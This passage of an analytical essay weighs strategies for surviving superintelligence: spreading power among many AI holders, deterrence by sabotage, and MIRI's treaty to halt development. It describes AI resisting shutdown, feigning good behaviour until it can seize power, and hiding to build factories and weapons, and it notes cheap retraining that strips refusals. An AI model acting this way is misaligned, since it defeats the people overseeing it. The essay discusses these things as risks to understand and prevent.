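Buterin's proposal therefore works best when alignment is fairly reliable but not reliable enough to depend on a single system. If alignment usually fails, having many projects makes failure nearly certain, at least if the misaligned systems attack.

Another problem with adding up the strength of aligned systems is that an American system and a Chinese system can each obey its owners perfectly and still use their strength against each other. Barak's total counts both as defenders, but they defend humanity only if their owners cooperate when a misaligned system appears.

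### The resilience view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach similar recommendations from nearly the opposite starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they reject the view of AI as an impending superintelligence and expect it to spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did. They want policy to aim at resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society prepares in advance so that shocks cause less damage and it can keep functioning.

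Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups. The first protects society broadly, for instance by supporting a free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, such as technical expertise in government. The third defends directly, through early-warning systems, incident reporting, and incentives for defenders such as software developers to adopt AI. They think these three groups would help whatever AI turns into. The fourth spreads power by promoting competition, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one. They concede that the measures in this last group might make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever appeared. They recommend these measures cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

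That concession makes it awkward to use their work to support Buterin. He recommends spreading power because superintelligence may be coming, but their recommendation assumes that it probably isn't.

Their case against nonproliferation, their term for policies that restrict powerful AI to a few actors, does apply here. If many applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A world that relies on restriction also has little to fall back on if someone steals a model or an alignment technique fails. And as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the restrictions working.

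Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a version of the case that depends less on AI progressing slowly. The essay, which announces a research organisation called STABL, sorts views of AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society and whether they take seriously the human and institutional bottlenecks that slow its effects. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both seriously, whereas many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics attend only to the power, and defenders of existing institutions attend only to the bottlenecks.

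They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely on aligning models or restricting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This view brings them closer to Buterin, but it doesn't settle the worry about the fourth group of measures, because losing control of capable models would matter more if they were everywhere and still improving quickly.

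Woollaston (2026) reported in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it against the risks, so the people who depend on it may be getting more exposed for now.

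The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replied to the 2025 essay at length. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest adopters, not the most cautious, set the pace at which AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic system, but a survey it cites found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies face even fewer obstacles. They can use their newest models for AI research immediately, so they would gain the most powerful abilities well before hospitals or power companies had built defences against those abilities.

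In its reply, AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and auditing are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they buy time, but doubts that they would work against a superintelligence. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that your adversary is either Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, or not Mossad. A good password will probably protect you from anyone else, but nothing you do will stop Mossad. Ordinary computer security assumes that you know which programs are on your side and that attackers won't spend a nation's resources on you in particular. Neither assumption would hold against a hostile superintelligence, so AI Futures Project would rather prevent one from being created.

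The joke is a good objection to a plan that relies on spam filters and slow institutions. It is weaker against Buterin's plan, because the defenders in it have powerful AIs of their own, and intelligence services do protect themselves against one another with some success. But the reply is right that the services do so partly by worrying constantly about whether their own agents are loyal, and Buterin's defenders would have to worry about the loyalty of their AIs.

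### Would the holders attack each other?

The threat discussed so far has been a misaligned AI. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, thinks spreading power could destroy humanity even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first human-level general AIs will follow their owners' orders. The first owners could try to stop anyone else from building one, but they may not dare, because the attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. More and more groups would then get AIs that can improve themselves. Eventually somebody would order theirs to hide, build self-copying factories, grow more intelligent and develop an unstoppable weapon, and whoever did this first would probably win. If factories on the surface were too easy to find, the AI could build them underground or away from Earth.

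Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He gives no payoffs, so the ones here are illustrative. Two holders, A and B, each choose whether to wait or strike. If both wait, each gets 10. If only one strikes, the attacker takes everything but loses some of it in the war, ending with 15, and the victim gets nothing. If both strike, each loses half of what it had and ends with 5.

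| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **A strikes** | 15, 0 | 5, 5 |

If B waits, A gets 15 by striking and 10 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 5 by striking and nothing by waiting. So A should strike either way, and so should B. They end up with 5 each, when they could have had 10 each if both had waited. Fear of later punishment might restrain them in a repeated game, but here the loser gets no second turn.

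The table assumes that a surprise attack on someone who waits always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *p*, and that a failed attacker loses everything while the victim keeps its 10. Striking a holder who waits is then worth 15*p* on average, which is less than 10 if *p* is below two-thirds. Waiting while the other side strikes is worth 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 5 if *p* is below one-half.

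When *p* is below one-half, neither side gains by striking, whatever the other does. Between one-half and two-thirds, each side does best to wait if it expects the other to wait, and to strike if it doesn't. They face Herd's dilemma only when *p* is above two-thirds. His conclusion holds only if a surprise attack is quite likely to work, which depends on how well an attacker can hide, how fast it can grow and how few resources the attack takes.

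*Hiding* raises *p* because nobody can interrupt an attack they don't know about. It also weakens the threat of retaliation if the survivors can't tell who struck them.

A small hidden project becomes dangerous by growing faster than everyone else. A project with 1% of the world's AI capability that doubles every month relative to everyone else will overtake the rest combined in about seven months. If it grows at the same rate as the rest, it stays at 1%. Hiding may well slow its growth, because a secret project can't openly buy chips or electricity. There is also some evidence that AI can't yet improve itself unaided. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The researchers take the possibility of self-improvement seriously and plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

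The easier an attack is, the more holders could attempt one. Suppose each holder has a 0.5% chance of attacking in a given year. The chance that at least one attacks is about 4% with nine holders and about 39% with a hundred. With more holders, though, each attacker also has more rivals to defeat. If it has a 90% chance of beating each one, independently, it beats all eight rivals about 43% of the time and all ninety-nine about three times in 100,000. Whether more holders means more danger therefore depends on whether one method of attack works against all of them. It might if they all run the same software, which is a good reason to want, as Buterin does, defences that cities and countries develop for themselves.

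Herd would probably reply that an attacker can choose its method. He quotes Eli Tyre, who says the trouble arises if some form of conflict favours attackers or the more intelligent side and someone can prepare for it cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these assumptions are reasonable because an aggressor will look for a weapon with exactly these properties. One such weapon may be enough, so it isn't very reassuring if most kinds of attack are expensive and easy to see.

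Herd questions how far the argument extends. He notes that the world has so far survived a nuclear standoff with nine participants, and thinks it could survive a handful of superintelligences under different governments, though not indefinitely. That suggests fewer holders than Buterin has in mind.

### The case that many is safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, by contrast, tentatively prefer many superintelligences to one, even if only one in ten turned out aligned. Their reasoning is close to that in the bargaining model Goldstein set out with Cappelen and Hawthorne. Humans might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

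In the simple defence model, a misaligned share of 90% would overwhelm any defence unless attacking were much harder than defending. The case for spreading power therefore relies on superintelligences making deals more often than they fight. Its proponents recognise this, and accept that if conflict were likely to persist, humanity might be safer gambling once on a single AI than living among many at war.

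Their own model of conflict shows how much depends on the others keeping up. The first AI starts preparing an attack as soon as it is able to. The second starts preparing a defence as soon as it is able to, but it arrives later. The first wins, and rules alone, if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the leading AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack and a second AI needs 10 days to prepare a defence. If the second AI is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and it survives. If it is 25 days behind, its defence is ready on day 35, which is too late. In one of their illustrations, someone who expects a lag of months but expects attacks and defences to take only days is at least 92% confident that a single AI will prevail.

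This agrees with Buterin's view that defence is hopeless against an actor who is far ahead. The basic model also builds in some of Herd's pessimism, because the first AI always attacks, there is only one round, and bargaining can't avert the fight. It is better read as describing what happens if everyone is as aggressive as Herd fears than as evidence that they will be.

### Deterrence by sabotage

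If the temptation to strike comes from the prospect of sole control of superintelligence, rivals could try to make sure that nobody gains it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that sought sole control would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert or electronic means and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres.

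Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. A country that had superintelligence to itself might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and an American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on steps of escalation and to talk constantly about what would provoke them. The main trigger they propose is AI research that runs entirely without people. Inspections could eventually replace some of the spying and sabotage.

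Unlike nuclear deterrence, in which each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, MAIM relies on a rival acting as soon as it sees a threatening project, before it has been harmed. So Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They also think leading AI projects are easy targets for now, because the data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

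The proposal has met a lot of criticism:

- **Incentives.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow it down and push it towards less risky methods.
- **Observation.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to see how far their rivals have got than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final stage to take months or years, which would leave time to notice.
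- **Escalation.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race, but warns that it could also lead to war. If projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

MAIM might help with Herd's problem while superintelligence still requires enormous data centres and only a few states can build them. It would help much less against a hundred holders, or against a system already building hidden factories. MAIM would also be harder to operate in Buterin's world, because a state would have to watch and threaten everyone who was keeping up.

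### Restraint instead of threats

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, has since proposed an alternative. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM's threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War by making a first strike official policy, since peace lasted then because neither side could get away with one.

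Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather as much intelligence as they can about each other's progress, and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which for him covers infrastructure and public training as well as hiding, dispersing and hardening the AI systems. He calls the result a "Resilient Equilibrium".

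Mazarr wants AI projects to be hard to attack, so that nobody is tempted to try, while Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them in ways that rivals could take for a bid for dominance. A vulnerable project invites attack, but a hidden and hardened one looks from outside much like the secret project that Herd fears, and Mazarr's plan would need unusually good intelligence to tell the two apart.

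The disagreement is mainly about how suddenly superintelligence would confer power. Mazarr expects it to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with advantages that take years to turn into factories or weapons. If so, no single moment is worth starting a war over, and restraint is sensible. He admits that this could change if a single decisive threshold appeared. Promises of restraint would then be hardest to keep, because each side would have the most to gain by breaking them.

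### Is power concentrating anyway?

A more practical objection to Buterin is that the world may not get to choose how widely power is spread. Frontier AI development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, and few organisations can afford it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) classes the concentration of power as an already observable risk and misaligned superintelligence as a speculative one. This suggests that a plan to spread power among many holders starts at a disadvantage, though it doesn't show that concentration is the worse danger.

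Narayanan and Kapoor see forces working the other way. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of matching any given model. Concentration and diffusion can happen at once, since last year's abilities can spread to thousands of holders while the newest ones stay with three or four companies. By Buterin's argument, that is enough diffusion only if last year's AI can still defend against this year's.

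Buterin has come to treat concentrated power as a threat in itself. His December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, says people value the progress that governments, companies and civil society bring but fear that any of them will grow too strong. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports his explanation that economies of scale now outpace the forces that used to counterbalance them. He proposes requiring the diffusion of technology and encouraging adversarial interoperability, which means building products that work with a dominant company's services without its permission.

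Buterin's remedy of required diffusion depends on a government strong enough to make the leading AI companies share their technology. Such a government would also be well placed to keep that technology for itself, and a company that had pulled far enough ahead might be able to refuse. The remedy is therefore most likely to work if governments adopt it early, while several companies and countries are still close in capability and none of them can refuse.

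## The case for preventing misaligned superintelligence altogether

Barak and Buterin both rely on aligned AIs to do most of the defending. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, doubts there will be any aligned AIs. If MIRI is right, even a careful company that builds superintelligence in the next few years will strengthen the attackers, and the defenders will have nothing comparable.

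MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes that claim and presents a draft treaty to stop anyone from trying to build superintelligence.

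### Why the first failure might be the last

MIRI first argues that AI won't stop improving at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. The birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Barak would not object to this, since in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he expected AIs to become superhuman in more and more respects within two to four years.

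An AI that can finish a difficult project lasting months has to keep returning to its goal when it meets obstacles. A person who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal is also an obstacle. MIRI says the AI doesn't need a survival instinct to resist that person, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the AI is running.

This persistence would be welcome if the AI had the right goal, but MIRI thinks developers can't reliably choose that goal. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into a program, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants. People ended up wanting other things, such as sweet and fatty food, and those cravings were a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

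The comparison with natural selection isn't exact. MIRI accepts that machine learning is much less random, and developers, unlike evolution, can notice a problem and try to fix it. But MIRI doubts that they would notice in time. You can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. Similarly, an AI that has no chance of taking over may behave well for reasons that disappear once it has one. So the real test comes when it could seize power, and developers can't try again if it fails.

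MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work 10,000 times faster than people. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would still take time, but the scientists could plan each one as carefully as a space probe launch and run simulations first. They could also prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to succeed.

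Much of the disagreement between MIRI and Barak is about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Barak assumes that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so researchers can develop and test safety methods now. MIRI expects many important problems to appear only when it is too late to experiment. It's hard to settle this by watching current models. If they behave well, Barak can take that as progress, while MIRI can reply that a system with nothing to gain from rebelling would behave the same way.

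People can favour prevention without sharing MIRI's confidence. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that this is already far too high. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

### Tools instead of superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a limit below superintelligence. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to "close the gates" to AGI and companies to build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these three traits. A program could be highly intelligent if it only designed proteins, and a general assistant is easier to control if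 it waits for a person at each step.

Aguirre would cap the computing power companies may use to train an AI and the computing power they may use to run it, since speed alone can make a system dangerous. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm it did, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. The riskiest systems would also need safety guarantees before anyone built them.

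He would want these limits even if researchers solved alignment. An obedient AGI could still give a few companies control of most of the economy, or frighten a rival country into war. This makes his case broader than MIRI's, but his limits may be harder to enforce, because customers will pay for autonomy and a programmer can turn a tool into something like an agent by writing a loop that keeps prompting it to continue.

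### How a treaty would work

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at MIRI provide a much more detailed draft, though they describe its numbers as best guesses.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would run it from day to day, and the two countries would try to get everyone else to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

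The main limits apply to training, and the draft measures them in FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
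| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could train another like it. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that it declares to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, under favourable conditions, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because a cluster of that size would take about a week to train a model with 10²² FLOP but two years to train one with 10²⁴.

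Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. The supply chain makes this easier, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inside the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

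Limiting hardware wouldn't be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could do it in a week without telling anybody. So the draft also prohibits research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them and track where they work.

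If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects. Such disruption resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. Putting the chips in known places also makes them easier to disable.

The draft agreement comes close to the purity standard. It is modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down but didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Barak finds the North Korean example reassuring because the world has coped with it. Scher and colleagues see it as the kind of failure their agreement can't allow even once, because they think a single superintelligence would be about as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war.

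They think the halt might need to last for decades, whereas milder proposals would only slow development. They suggest keeping it in place until alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree on what works.

The draft may already need stricter rules. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, it wasn't clear that running existing models could speed up AI research much. Models have since taken on more of that research, so inspectors would probably now also have to check what the permitted models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder.

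### The vulnerable world hypothesis

An AI with the wrong goals is one of several dangers that new technology might bring. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

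According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

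The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. Second, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

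He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could exploit these weaknesses:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause it | A nuclear first strike after which the victim can't retaliate |
| 2b | A great many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
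| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, disastrous flaw | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Bostrom places a race to superintelligence under type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

With Type 1, even a tiny fraction of people matters. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy and that no threat would deter them. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000 attackers. He guesses that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from this type of technology by only 5% or 10%, since nobody knows in advance how few attackers would be enough.

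Bostrom concludes that general protection would require two things the world lacks: policing that can stop almost any forbidden act before it happens, and global governance strong enough to make every state comply. For the policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He does not say that the world should build either the policing or the governance, and he warns that they could lead to permanent tyranny. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

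Scher and colleagues are less cautious and think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would lead to at least one technology that is both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. If so, the tolerable share of misaligned AI is close to zero. Even a misaligned AI with a thousandth of the world's AI capability might cause disaster, because it would only have to find that technology and use it.

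The hypothesis also gives even people who dislike surveillance a reason to prevent superintelligence. A superintelligence could discover new technologies, including catastrophic ones, much faster than human scientists do. A ban on superintelligence might be less intrusive, because inspectors can watch a few thousand data centres instead of eight billion people.

### Barak's reply

Barak expects aligned systems to discover dangerous technologies first. He also objects in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that Bostrom's 2019 paper depends on governments having little capacity for prevention. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mobilised quickly and imposed harsh restrictions on their citizens.

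Discovering a weapon first helps if you can build a defence against it. In the example of the easy nuclear bomb there is no defence, so the discoverer's best option is to keep the secret for as long as possible and then police everybody. Barak's aligned systems could perhaps do that policing, but they would need something like the surveillance Bostrom describes.

The pandemic is weaker evidence than Barak suggests. Lockdowns could work even though many people broke them, because a virus spreads more slowly if most people stay at home. But if the police stopped nine-tenths of Bostrom's 8,000 attackers, the other 800 would still destroy hundreds of cities. The restrictions also came after the outbreak had started. Bostrom already expected governments to take extreme measures after a visible disaster, but he worries that they won't have time. He thinks a dangerous discovery might leave only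 hours or days to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build.

International agreement could take longer still. Both superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. So although COVID-19 is fairly good evidence that the public will accept drastic rules in an emergency, it is weak evidence about whether rival governments would give up a technology they each want.

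### The pivotal act

One group could also try to impose a ban rather than negotiate one. A *pivotal act* is an action, usually a single one, that an aligned AI takes to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example, which he offers as an illustration rather than a plan, is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train large models. *Success without dignity* notes that people often use this idea when discussing how to stop others from deploying dangerous systems, though its author prefers a different framing.

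To prevent misaligned superintelligence altogether, a careful project has to get ahead of all the others and align its AI well enough to trust it with one enormous task, taking away everyone else's ability to build a rival. The project can then stop, and humanity can take as long as it needs to work out how to build superintelligence safely. But chip factories can be rebuilt, so somebody would have to repeat the task or stay in charge.

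A pivotal act would prevent misaligned superintelligence through dominance, since the AI performing it would first have to meet the balance-of-power goal in its most extreme form. Barak would use such superiority to contain misaligned systems, whereas a pivotal act would use it to prevent them from ever appearing. A pivotal act also requires the single dominant AI that Buterin most wants to avoid. Bostrom observes that, if avoiding devastation were all that mattered, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency.

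MIRI now rejects this route because it thinks nobody knows how to align the first artificial superintelligence (ASI). In its words, "you don't thereby 'have' an ASI; rather, the ASI has you". A failed pivotal act could be worse than doing nothing, since a misaligned AI would then have the power to overcome all opposition.

### Dangerous knowledge

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that superintelligence would be dangerous even if every system did what its user wanted. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows whether any exist, but if they do, a superintelligence could find one much sooner than human scientists would.

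His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to one historian, but its attacks killed only dozens. The cult had the motive and some of the materials but lacked the competence, which a superintelligence could supply.

Developers can train an AI to refuse such requests, but Nielsen expects other people to undo this. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a public model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Armies and some open-source developers may not want the restrictions at all. Nielsen concludes that unless one organisation with an aligned superintelligence rises to "totalitarian dominance", others will build their own, and some of them will want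 very different things from it.

Neither keeping aligned systems stronger nor preventing misaligned ones deals well with an AI that obeys a cult. Aguirre's proposal does better because it would keep the most powerful general systems from existing, whether or not they obey.

Nielsen also thinks alignment research can make things worse. Training on human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become a successful product, and that success helped start the race to superintelligence. He fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. This is hard to judge because nobody knows how fast the race would have gone without them.

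He diagnoses the problem much as MIRI does, but his remedy is closer to Buterin's. He wants more people to work on defensive technology and better governance outside the AI companies, and admits that he can't see a complete path from that work to safety.

### Objections to a ban

The most obvious problem is that enforcement may fail. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A thousand hidden H100s would be a serious violation and, at the speed assumed for the 16-chip limit, would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. But they would need more than three years to go a hundred times beyond it, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers a long time to notice. The treaty therefore can't guarantee that nobody exceeds the limit, but it could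 keep cheats from going far beyond it, as long as training methods don't improve much.

The danger is greater if a government breaks the agreement openly. Its chips would already be in its own data centres, and it might build a superintelligence before anyone could intervene. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could extend the time between breaking the agreement and building a superintelligence to a decade or more. They chose to let people keep using the chips, and they rely on other governments to act quickly.

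Critics also worry that a ban would hold back careful developers and let the least careful take the lead. If a secret project built a superintelligence, there would be no aligned superintelligences to counter it, because everyone else would have kept the agreement.

Suppose an open race has a probability *r* of ending in disaster. Under a ban, somebody cheats and builds superintelligence with probability *c*, and the cheat's system then causes disaster with probability *q*. The ban reduces the risk if

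*cq* < *r*.

If *q* is 90%, someone who also puts *r* at 90%, as MIRI roughly does, should prefer the ban unless cheating is certain to succeed. Someone who puts the risk of extinction, *r*, at 10% should prefer it only if *c* is below about 11%, which means the ban must be quite likely to hold. The calculation leaves out what happens afterwards, which could favour either side. Researchers might use the delay to make superintelligence safer, or waste it and face the same race later.

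Buterin's supporters would have a different objection, that the treaty would gather chips into monitored buildings and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology ever built. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a single company to win the race, but weaker against someone who expects many holders of the technology to keep up with one another.

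Finally, even a successful halt has downsides, because superintelligence might cure diseases that will otherwise kill many people during decades of waiting. Aguirre thinks Tool AI could still transform medicine and speed up science, and Scher and colleagues would allow specialised AI for uses such as drug discovery. Neither proposal can show how many cures would require superintelligence.

The losses would be much greater if the halt never ended. Bostrom regards a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence would stop much less progress, but under the draft treaty either the United States or China could veto any proposal to relax it, even after most researchers agreed that it was safe to resume development.

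## Does holding most of the resources secure most of the influence?

Barak's case for keeping aligned systems stronger assumes that a larger share of the world's resources brings correspondingly more influence over what happens. This isn't obviously true, since rich countries sometimes lose wars to poor ones and small parties sometimes decide who governs. The main argument for the assumption comes from game theory and starts with simple board games.

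### Strategy stealing in games

In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if she had gone second. If it required a square she already held, she could take any other free square, because an extra mark never hurts her. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

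Game theorists call this a strategy-stealing argument. "Stealing" means that the first player can use any strategy the second player could have used. The argument works when both sides have the same moves with the same results and an extra move is never a disadvantage. It shows only that the second player can't be guaranteed a win, not how the first player should play.

### Taylor's symmetry argument

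Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, applies similar reasoning to many players who act at once. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of some total, such as all the resources humanity's descendants might ever reach. The shares are never negative and add up to one. They may also depend on an unknown fact about the world.

The game must be symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on what it and the others do, but not on who it is. If two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares.

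Taylor proves that in such a game a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can get at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, where *k* is a whole number greater than one. The coalition has to know the other side's strategy. Suppose *k* is 100, so that people make up 99% of the players and a misaligned AI makes up 1%. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The people divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's side.
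2. Each group independently adopts the AI's strategy. If the AI chooses at random among several plans, each group does the same with the same odds.
3. There are now 100 equally large sides using one strategy. Because the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.
4. The AI can therefore expect 1% of the total, and the people can expect 99%.

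The 99 groups don't need to coordinate with one another, and each needs only as much internal coordination as the AI's side has. This helps because, as Taylor notes, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a large one would struggle to keep a shared plan secret.

A majority that doesn't divide evenly into such groups may get less than its proportional share. Suppose five people each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and the others divide the money. Two people who agree to choose different colours will always come out ahead of the other three when their results are combined. The three can form one pair that does just as well, but the person left over has to pay. The shortfall is small when the majority is very large. A coalition with 60% of the players can be sure of only 50% of the total, but one with 98.5%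 can be sure of about 98.48%.

In some symmetric games the majority can do much better than its proportional share. Suppose there are 1,000 options, and the players who choose the most popular one divide the whole prize. If the majority secretly picks an option at random and all its members choose it, that option will always be the most popular. Each of the other players has a one in a thousand chance of guessing it, so the minority gets at most a thousandth of the prize on average. The majority can only do this well if it acts together and keeps its choice secret.

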